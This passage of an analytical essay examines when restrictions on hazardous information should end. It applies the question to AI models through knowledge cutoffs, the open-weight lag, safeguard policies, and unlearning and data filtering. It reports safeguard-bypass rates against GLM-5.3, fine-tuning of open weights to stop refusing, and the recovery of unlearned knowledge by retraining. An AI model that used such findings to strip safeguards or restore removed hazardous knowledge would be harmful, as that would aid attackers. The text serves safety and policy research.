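Waiting also gives the holder time to learn more before making an irreversible decision, but this helps little if nobody reviews the restriction later.

### Delay has victims too

Delay can also cause irreversible harm, since people may die waiting for a defence. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can say which of them an earlier release would have prevented.

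Smaller cases have the same structure. In June 2004 the US Department of Homeland Security urged regulators to keep reports of large telephone outages secret because it feared terrorists would use them as a "virtual road map". An article in Communications of the ACM objected that secrecy usually gives only a false sense of security. The reports could also show customers and engineers which networks kept failing, and a company has less reason to fix failures that are kept secret.

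### One dissenter can publish

A secret that several people hold lasts only until one of them decides to publish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this is likely to happen even if everyone involved has good intentions. In their model, N people can each publish a finding, and each does so if they estimate that publication would do more good than harm. If publication would in fact be harmful and each person has a probability p of misjudging it, the formula Grimes used for leaks also gives the chance that at least one of them publishes:

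1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the true value of publishing is −1 and each person's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Then p, the chance that any one person wrongly favors publishing, is about 16%. The chance of a mistaken publication is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member can publish alone, the most optimistic one decides for the whole group.

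The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium fission could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues say this started the British bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Other scientists were doing similar experiments at the time, so the secret would have lasted only if all of them had kept quiet.

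Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position hold back unless the group as a whole would agree. They can vote, defer to an existing institution, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop combining genes from different organisms until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar the following February.

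Bostrom and colleagues admit that the principle would probably have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers, since few of the others with access would have voted to publish them. A reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasises their concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong, and that a fair vote might include outsiders. Including outsiders makes sense for evidence that a government has misled the public, but it is harder for a dangerous sequence, because explaining the choice to more voters tells more people that the sequence exists.

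The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block a release, because the most pessimistic member then decides. If four agencies each hold a veto and make the same errors as before, a document whose release would do one unit of net good has about a 50% chance of staying secret by mistake. American declassification works partly this way when a record contains information from several agencies. A single scientist can therefore end a long restriction too soon, or a single agency can prolong it unnecessarily.

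### Indefinite restrictions escape review

If a restriction has no end date, nobody may ever have to decide whether it should continue. *In Re Sealing & Non-Disclosure of Pen/Trap/2703(D) Orders* (Smith, 2008) is an unusually clear example. Smith, a federal magistrate judge in Houston, approved orders that let investigators monitor whom suspects phoned or emailed and obtain their customer records. Between 1995 and 2007, judges there sealed 3,886 such orders "until further order of the court", and all but nine were still secret in 2008. Stanford CIS (2019) described the same problem in federal courts more generally, where surveillance files often stayed sealed well past any need.

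An investigation into one drug dealer's phone rarely needs protection for 13 years. The restriction lasted that long because no later order ended it, not because the judges decided it should. Smith concluded that the constitutional limits on gag orders and the public's right to see court records required a fixed expiry date. According to Techdirt's *How Certain Judges Let The Feds Hide Questionable Spying Activity*, he then began to set time limits and make prosecutors apply for any extension, which he called more work but necessary.

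### Dates, events and renewals compared

Fixed-date, event-triggered and renewable restrictions differ mainly in who has to make the case for a change.

| Form | Who has to make the case | How predictable is the end? | How can people abuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Anyone who wants secrecy after the date | Very | The holder picks the longest period allowed |
| Event | Usually whoever wants release and says the event has happened | Hardly, since the event may never happen | The holder defines the event vaguely or withholds what others need to bring it about |
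| Renewal | The holder, at every review | The review dates are known, the end is not | The holder renews out of habit |

A fixed date works well when the danger expires on a known schedule, or when arguing over each case would take too long. Google's Project Zero can publish software flaws on a set day without having to persuade anyone. But a fixed date doesn't change when new information arrives. If misuse turns out to get easier every year, a date based on the first example comes more than a year too early. An adversary can also plan around a publicly known date.

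Ending a restriction when a specified event occurs lets its length adapt to circumstances, provided that everyone can see whether the event has happened. The article *Invention Secrecy Act* reports that the US patent office lifted 6,575 wartime secrecy orders after the Second World War, whose end nobody could dispute. The promise to release the botulinum sequence once an antitoxin existed was harder for others to check, because the holder controlled the material needed to test for one.

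Renewal puts the burden on the holder, but that burden can be light, as the yearly review of American patent secrecy orders shows. According to FAS's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, officials lifted only 81 of roughly 6,000 orders from fiscal 2020 to 2024, which implies a half-life of about 250 years. The orders also bind people outside the government, including private inventors in whose work it has no property interest. FAS (2017) counted 39 new orders of this kind in fiscal 2017.

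Requiring better reasons for a restriction helps only if the requirement covers everything being kept secret. Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* describes two appeal court decisions that require American prosecutors to justify gag orders in detail. But grand jury secrecy rules can keep the supporting applications sealed indefinitely, even after an investigation has become widely known. By then the information has lost much of its exclusivity, and the public still cannot see whether the judge had good grounds for the order.

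Holders can also use any of the three forms to hide things that are not dangerous. Smith cited a Supreme Court decision against a Florida law that permanently barred grand jury witnesses from revealing their own testimony. The court saw that officials could use the law to silence people who knew of their misconduct. Swire's follow-up paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates secrecy that improves security from secrecy that helps a firm beat its rivals. A company can easily claim security reasons for secrecy that has a commercial motive.

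Since the rates in the model are seldom known, the best default for hazardous information is probably a restriction that must be renewed and that ends early if a defence spreads. The holder could use a rough calculation to set the date of the first review, and would then have to show that the information is still current and exclusive. Someone other than the holder should decide whether to renew, and the case for secrecy should get harder to make each time, as it does when American records reach 25, 50 and 75 years. For a virus sequence or a weapon design, an honest reviewer might still renew the restriction for decades.

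### When age is a reason to restrict

Privacy law often does the reverse, restricting information that was public when it was new. Under Britain's *Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974*, many convictions become "spent" after a period without another offence, and the act penalises unauthorised disclosure of them. The government's guide *Rehabilitation Periods* gives the periods in force since October 2023. An adult's prison sentence of up to a year becomes spent 12 months after it ends. A sentence of more than one year and up to four becomes spent four years after it ends, and most longer ones after seven. Life sentences never become spent, nor do sentences of more than four years for certain serious offences. A new conviction during the period usually extends it, and people may still have to declare spent convictions in cases listed in an exceptions order.

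In the best-known case, the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two official notices in 1998 announcing an auction of property belonging to Mario Costeja González, who owed social security payments. Years later, a Google search for his name still led to the notices. In 2010 he complained to the Spanish data protection authority, which rejected his complaint against the newspaper but upheld the one against Google.

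In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* that people can have links to outdated information about them removed from searches for their names. The CJEU accepted that the newspaper notices in the case, then 16 years old, were true and lawful. But it held that continuing to use accurate data can become unlawful "in the course of time", once the data are no longer relevant to their purpose. It made an exception where the public has a stronger interest in the information, for instance because the person has a role in public life.

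Both patterns can be right under this model. The danger of releasing a patrol route falls as the route ages, while the harm from hiding it stays roughly the same, so at some point officials should release it. With an old debt, the benefit of access falls. A lender has good reason to know about last year's unpaid bill but little reason to know about one from 16 years ago, though the older one may be just as embarrassing to the debtor. Suppose a search result does its subject 10 units of harm a year indefinitely, while its value to the public starts at 40 units a year and halves every four years. The link should stay up for eight years, until its value has fallen to 10 units a year, and then come down.

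The same reasoning applies to the exceptions. The public's interest in a murderer's record or a politician's past may always outweigh the harm of revealing it.

Critics doubt that courts and companies can weigh these interests well. Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Google Spain v. Gonzáles*, complain that the ruling never explicitly mentions freedom of expression and that it puts privacy above the public's interest "as a rule", whereas the European Court of Human Rights gives privacy and freedom of expression equal weight. They also doubt that a search company is the right party to strike the balance. De Baets (2016), in *A Historian's View on the Right to Be Forgotten*, quotes a legal scholar's warning that a draft European law, applied in full, would outlaw almost all research in contemporary history. Old information may be worth more to a historian than new information, so it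 may be wrong to assume that information loses value with age.

Removing a link is a mild restriction, which answers part of this criticism. The newspaper's page stays online, and someone who searches for the address of the auctioned property instead of its owner's name may still find it. The removal only takes away an easy way to get from a name to a profile of the person, which hardly existed before search engines. Google can also restore the link if the person later runs for office, whereas nobody can withdraw a virus sequence that others have already copied.

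## Whether an AI model's hazardous knowledge goes out of date

A language model learns from a huge collection of text and stores what it learns in numbers called weights. The weights stop changing when training ends, so the model has no information about later events unless someone supplies it. The model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which its training text includes little or no material. Retraining is expensive, so people often use a model long after its cutoff. If its dangerous knowledge went out of date as fast as a list of stolen passwords, an old model would become safe without anyone doing anything.

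### Why the cutoff is blurred

Developers usually give a model's training cutoff as a single month, but its knowledge fades out gradually, and at different times for different subjects. People go on writing about an event for years, so the training text has relatively little about the last few months before the cutoff. Newly collected web data also includes many old pages. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that these old pages, and failures to remove duplicates, can make a model's effective cutoff differ from the official one.

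A model's answer may be out of date and carry no warning. When Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 model about factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood, it applied older American limits with no sign of doubt. That level became the European Union's limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's apparent cutoff.

To estimate cutoffs from the outside, Pęzik and colleagues used a language model to draft some 8,400 questions from about 80,000 news items published from 2021 to 2025. They kept 1,713 (about seven a week) that were hard to answer before the news came out, such as the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. Another language model marked each answer from 0 to 2 by comparing it with the correct one, and its marks agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 500 questions.

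A statistical method then finds the dates when the average mark changes abruptly. It usually divides the marks, in date order, into stretches, choosing the division with the lowest total of two things: the squared differences between each mark and the average of its stretch, and a fixed penalty for each break. Suppose six successive marks are 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. As a single stretch they average 1, and the squared differences add up to 6. A break in the middle reduces that sum to zero, so the method adds the break if the penalty is less than 6. Without a penalty, it would add a break wherever the mark changed, even if the change came from a lucky guess.

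| Model | Cutoff according to its developer | Cutoff according to the model | Changes that the test found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3, large version (Google) | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Gemma 3, small version (Google) | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
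| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Grok-4's knowledge ended about when xAI said it did, but GPT-OSS-120B did badly on events from the last ten months before its official cutoff. Asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable, and in these five cases the date it gave was too early. The two Gemma models have the same official cutoff, but their last changes are four months apart, so the result may also depend on a model's size.

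Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier of two changes may mark the end of a first phase of training, after which the developer added only selected newer material. However, at least eleven models from nine developers have a change in the second half of February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have all finished a phase of training in the same fortnight. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the developers may have used the same source of web text.

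The test is also a limited measure of whether a model's hazardous knowledge is out of date. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions about events after December 2024, but developers often train models to decline such questions, so a refusal doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge. All the questions come from eleven American and British news sites, so the test provides little evidence about when a model's knowledge of chemistry or software flaws ends.

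### Which of a model's abilities age

A model's training cutoff matters most for specific facts, such as passwords, staff lists and the software a company runs. If such facts have a half-life of one year, a quarter are still current two years after the cutoff. General science hardly goes out of date, so a model that could explain the chemistry of a poison in 2024 will explain it just as well in 2034.

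Skills such as finding mistakes in programs do not age with the training cutoff either, because the user supplies the current facts, such as code written this morning. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview. The model's training text did not need to describe those flaws. A skill like this becomes less dangerous only when defenders have fixed the flaws it can find, and new code keeps introducing more.

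It can be hard to tell whether a model finds software flaws through skill or memory. Irregular, a security research firm, tested how well the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could find flaws in open-source programs. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the firm examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. Some of that success might not extend to newer programs. But *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic used the model to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and in wireless and graphics drivers.

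Search tools let a model look up information newer than its training cutoff. They don't always work, since a model may not realise that a question depends on the date, but a user who knows what has changed can paste it in. Anthropic's researchers gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. According to Kumari, the model combined the two into a working exploit in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention. An old cutoff gives little protection against somebody who can supply the newer information.

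### When comparable models become freely available

A restriction on a model also stops working when somebody else releases a model that can do the same things without the restriction. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the weights and lets people use it only through the developer's own service, where the developer can monitor requests, ban users and withdraw the model. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, run it privately and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

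The restriction can therefore stay useful for roughly the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model of similar ability. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also tested them on simulated company networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), has made similar comparisons.

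| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Overall | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Overall | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking, long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | 4 months | AISI |

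The newest estimate is for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, put the model about four months behind the leading American systems, according to the Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

The lag could be shorter than these figures, because AISI did not try hard to get the best performance out of the open-weight models. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, and some open-weight models trail by more. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found Kimi K3, released in July, significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models. AISI also warns against applying its results to other abilities, so the results are not evidence of how long a restriction on biological knowledge would last.

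In September, Anthropic announced that the models it had been worried about had "now arrived". *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public in April because of its hacking ability. On a test that used flaws in part of the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against the safeguarded Claude models.

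Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in making open-weight models look dangerous. But the US government's testers agreed that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Irregular found that it was well behind the best closed models of the time. It completed three of 13 simulated attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar test. By the time GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with a model from April, the leading companies had better ones.

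The AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open-weight models. But GLM-5.3's weights had been available for little more than a month, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

### What a few months can buy

A lag of a few months is useful if defenders can do most of their work in that time. Suppose a closed model can find a certain set of flaws, and defenders with access to it fix half of the remaining flaws in each period of a given length. The table shows how many they will have fixed before an open-weight model can find the same flaws.

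| Time to fix half of the remaining flaws | Fixed with a 4-month lag | Fixed with a 7-month lag | Fixed with a 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 94% | 99% | over 99% |
| 3 months | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 12 months | 21% | 33% | 44% |

If defenders are slow, a restriction of this length leaves most of the flaws unfixed. Faster repair helps more than a longer lag, since ten months at the slowest rate fixes fewer flaws than four months at the middle rate. In biology, four months would hardly be enough to develop a new drug, let alone distribute it.

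Developers also find it hard to predict how soon others will match their models. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came out less than three months later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another closed model, came out in the same month as Mythos Preview. According to the research group Epoch AI, some sceptics considered the two equally good on a range of hacking tests.

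### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI was the first well-known developer to release a language model in stages because of fears about misuse. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could write several paragraphs of plausible English, and said people might use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. At first it published only a small version, with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

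Between the stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and worked with outside researchers studying the model. As a partial countermeasure, it also released a program that could recognise about 95% of the full model's output. In August, before OpenAI had released the full model, two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of it, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI had therefore lost most of its exclusivity after six months, but it kept the restriction for another three.

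In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many critics concluded that the danger had been exaggerated from the start. The delay may also have helped, but nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. Unlike a single release, the staged release at least allowed the company to stop if it saw trouble.

### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

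Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for a more specific reason. The model could find complex flaws, turn them into exploits and combine the exploits into complete attacks, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. To give defenders a head start, in April 2026 the company gave access only to organisations that build or defend important software, through Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page, the partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 more organisations got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

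The programme had no fixed end date. In May, Anthropic wrote that it would release models of this class to the public once it had developed much stronger safeguards, and that no company yet had them. It repeated this on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations to the programme, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, its first model of this class for the general public, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) of Fortune reported. Anthropic said it had improved its safeguards over several months and they were now good enough. That may well be true, but Anthropic wanted to sell the model and also decided when the condition for release had been met, within a week of saying that the safeguards did not exist.

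Fable 5 came with programs that check requests for dangerous uses of computing, biology or chemistry. If they find one, a weaker model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* says this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic offered a version called Mythos 5 to partners it had already vetted. The public thus got most of the model's abilities after two months, but access to its full hacking ability remained restricted.

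Kira Nolan reports in *Zhipu Shipped a 1M Open-Weight Frontier on Huawei Silicon* that, three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off both models for every customer. The next morning, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to its subscribers and promised to publish the weights within days. A government can order a company to switch off a closed model, but no order could have recalled copies of GLM-5.2's weights after Z.ai published them.

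On 6 October Anthropic opened its vetted access to more security teams, in three tiers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the lowest tier covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and the next adds authorised test attacks. The least restricted tier is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids, and Anthropic vets its members with the US government.

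Defenders found far more flaws during the head start than they are known to have fixed. CNA reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July. Some partners also fixed many flaws. One release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and Mozilla fixed all 271 of the Firefox flaws mentioned earlier. Both organisations could assign their own staff to fix their own code.

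Volunteers who maintain open-source software did worse. By 22 May, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic asked for trust instead of publishing details. Anthropic replied, in effect, that it was still early in the 90-day disclosure period, though it admitted that maintainers were overloaded.

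By November, after GLM-5.3 had come out, Anthropic's dashboard still showed patches for only about 12% of the flaws of all severities it had reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a lower count by VulnCheck, which found only 217 flaws, or about 4%, marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, checked 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe security flaws.

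Most of the reported open-source flaws were still unpatched when an open-weight model of similar ability became available, even allowing for how recently some were reported. The head start helped well-staffed companies much more than it helped the volunteers whose code those companies often use.

### Should others' carelessness end a restriction?

Several developers have reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets four conditions for doing this. The company must confirm that the danger has changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

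From 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a similar clause, under which the company would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate it. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the industry, so more of its strictest measures depend on what others do. Google DeepMind notes in its framework that some safeguards are much less effective unless the whole field adopts them. Meta included the comparison in its 2025 framework by asking whether a model would *uniquely* enable a catastrophe.

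The case for such clauses is that a safeguard attackers can easily avoid prevents little harm but still hinders defenders. Cost will not keep attackers away from open-weight models, since AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with a comparable Claude model. If only careful developers keep their restrictions, security teams may also move to a less careful developer's model, and the careful developers then lose influence over how people use AI.

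The main objection is that the least careful developer then decides when restrictions end for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse. Small increases in harm can also add up. If ten companies each drop their safeguards because doing so would add only 5% to the existing harm, together they add 50%, and each can cite the others as its reason. A rival's release may also not justify dropping safeguards if the rival's model is harder to use or less reliable, because removing them from a better model would help people who had failed to misuse the rival's.

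The lag limits what these clauses can justify. GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview, so it could have justified relaxing the safeguards on Mythos Preview, but not on the stronger models released since. If open-weight models stay about four months behind, a developer can never use them to justify releasing its newest model without safeguards. Companies have an interest in overlooking the difference between models that have been matched and newer ones that haven't, and they judge for themselves whether a rival's model is comparable.

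A better clause would apply only to the ability that the rival's model has, and an outside tester such as AISI or CAISI would make the comparison. A developer could also relax its safeguards for vetted defenders first, as Anthropic did a week after publishing its tests of GLM-5.3. This gives defenders a stronger model and adds little for attackers who already have an open-weight one.

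## Removing or locking hazardous knowledge in AI models

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or running a program that checks for them, leaves the dangerous knowledge inside the model, where anyone who gets past these safeguards can use it. Removing the knowledge protects better, but if a restriction should last only two years, the developer will want the knowledge back afterwards. A time-limited restriction therefore needs a method that is easy for the developer to reverse but hard for outsiders. The method should also spare harmless knowledge, since much of what can help make a virus more dangerous also helps in making vaccines.

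If the developer and outsiders have the same model weights, making a restriction easier for the developer to lift also makes it easier for outsiders to remove. Any further training that restores the knowledge works for both, and the developer's only advantages are more money and better data. The developer can avoid this problem by keeping something outsiders lack, such as a copy of the model from before the restriction or a removed component that can be put back.

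### Unlearning after training

Researchers need a way to test whether dangerous knowledge has been removed from a model, but publishing a test made of dangerous facts would itself create an information hazard. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using 4,157 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of dangerous knowledge. The questions cover biology, computer security and chemistry, and cost over $200,000 to develop. The team withheld another 122 biology questions that it judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public test seems a reasonable substitute for the more sensitive one.

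The best-known unlearning method from this work is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which it passes from layer to layer. RMU retrains the model on two collections of text, one about the subject to remove and one about anything else. On the first collection, it pushes the activations at a chosen layer towards a fixed random target, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains. On the second, it holds them close to what they were before. The retraining minimises the sum

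L = average of ‖a_new(x) − c·u‖² over the text to forget + α × average of ‖a_new(x) − a_old(x)‖² over the text to keep.

Here a_old(x) and a_new(x) are the activations for a text x before and after retraining, u is the random direction, c sets how far to push the activations in that direction, and α sets the weight given to preserving everything else. When someone asks the retrained model about virology, its later layers receive something close to noise.

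The scores below come from a forerunner of RMU in the first version of Li and colleagues' paper. That method used a similar sum, but pushed the activations towards those of a model told it was a novice in the subject. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Zephyr (7 billion weights), before and after | Yi (34 billion weights), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 65.5% → 29.3% | 76.3% → 30.9% |
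| Hazardous computer security | 42.9% → 24.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% |
| General knowledge | 58.5% → 57.0% | 72.9% → 69.0% |

General knowledge dropped only slightly on average, but the losses were uneven. Zephyr kept most of its knowledge of college biology but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which students and defenders need. Li and colleagues didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

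The low biology scores may also exaggerate how precisely the method worked. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always picking the longest answer, with no knowledge of biology, would score 46% on the biology questions. The model's score of 29% is well below that, which suggests that unlearning disrupted how it handled the questions as well as what it knew.

A developer can easily lift a restriction imposed by unlearning. Li and colleagues suggest serving the altered model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists, so the developer could end the restriction by giving everyone the original. But later training often restores the unlearned knowledge, sometimes unintentionally. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) adds that the unlearning method RMU requires a lot of compute and that its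 changes to the weights are not interpretable. An outside reviewer therefore could not confirm from the weights alone that a restriction was in place.

### Forgetting that is really damage

A model can also fail a test of dangerous knowledge because it has stopped working properly. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) checks 12 unlearning methods for this problem by measuring how much each one changed the sensitivity of a model's weights to three kinds of text: the subject to forget, harmless material from the same field, and general prose. A precise method would greatly change sensitivity to the subject to forget and barely change sensitivity to the other two.

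None of the 12 methods came close to that on Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, when the target was the knowledge in WMDP. Three methods changed almost nothing, four changed the harmless neighbouring material at least as much as the target, and four damaged the model's handling of all text. Only RMU changed the target more than anything else, by 7.1% against 6.0% for the neighbouring material. It cut the share of correct answers by 48% on the hazardous questions and by 28% on virology, college biology and computer security.

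The four destructive methods reduced the hazardous scores to the level of guessing, so they would look successful on a simple test. Three of them also seemed to resist attack, but only because they had removed so much of the model's general ability that it could hardly learn anything from a short course of training. When Ataee and Triantafillou tried to reteach the forgotten material, these three models regained about one percentage point at most, while the RMU model regained 27. A regulator who checked only for low scores and slow recovery would have approved the most damaged models.

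These results depend on the model as well as the method. RMU had almost no effect on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and on Zephyr it affected neighbouring material at least as much as the target. Sensitivity is also an indirect measure, because nobody has an independent way to establish where a model stores a piece of knowledge.

### Leaving the subject out of the training data

Leaving hazardous text out of a model's training data can avoid the need to make the model unlearn it later. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without the dangerous parts of biology. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

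To save computing, the researchers filtered the text in two stages. A simple program kept every document that contained fewer than two words from a list of technical terms, which was more than 90% of them. A small language model then classified the rest. The strictest version skipped the second stage and deleted every document the program had flagged, about 8% of documents in the main part of training and 9% in the final part. A milder version used both stages in the final part and deleted 5% there. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

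The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on the version of the hazardous biology test that is hardest to pass by tricks. The effect of filtering lasted through further training on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text, over ten times as much as earlier unlearning methods could withstand. The team tried to strengthen the effect by adding documents full of false biology, but this often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

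The filter also removes harmless documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Losing the harmless ones would hardly affect a model's scores on general tests, though a microbiologist using the model might notice gaps in its knowledge.

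Filtering training data can't stop a model from using information that someone supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific paper's summary and a question about it, the models answered well. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of dangerous text, stopped them from doing this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack they tried. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can look up the right paper could also read it without the model. But that person may not understand the paper.

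Developers of hosted models can use the same weakness to make filtering reversible. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the missing knowledge in a separate database that the model can consult only when working for trusted users. The developer could lift the restriction by opening the database to everyone. Without a database, the developer has to train the model further on the missing documents or train a new one. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that material added after the main training may be less effective than material included from the start.

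### Suppressing a subject during training

Filters miss some documents on a subject, and a model can also learn a good deal about it from documents that mention it in passing. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) tried to counteract this by using some of the deleted documents as negative examples. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and deleted the documents with the most medical content, up to 20% of the training text. An ordinary training step adjusts the weights to make the next word of a text more likely. After every 50 such steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the most medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

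They then trained each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens it needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Weights in the model | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
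| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage of suppression grew steadily with model size, while RMU added little to filtering at any size. Suppression modestly reduced harmless knowledge. The largest suppressed model did somewhat worse than the filtered one on biology questions and slightly worse on general questions.

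Even after the twentyfold increase, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's original training data, or roughly as much text as 15 or 20 novels. In a longer test on medical questions, the suppressed model also lost its lead over one from which the researchers had deleted individual medical words and phrases. Glarou and Jaggi claim only that the method makes relearning harder, and they have not tested it on a dangerous subject or a larger model.

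No single figure describes how long filtering lasts, so it would also be wrong to multiply O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens by 20. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models caught up after about 0.1 million tokens, while Shilov and colleagues' needed 85 to 92 million in an experiment with biology articles from Wikipedia. The three teams removed different subjects from models of different sizes. They also set different standards for recovery, and predicting the wording of medical papers is easier than answering hard questions about viruses.

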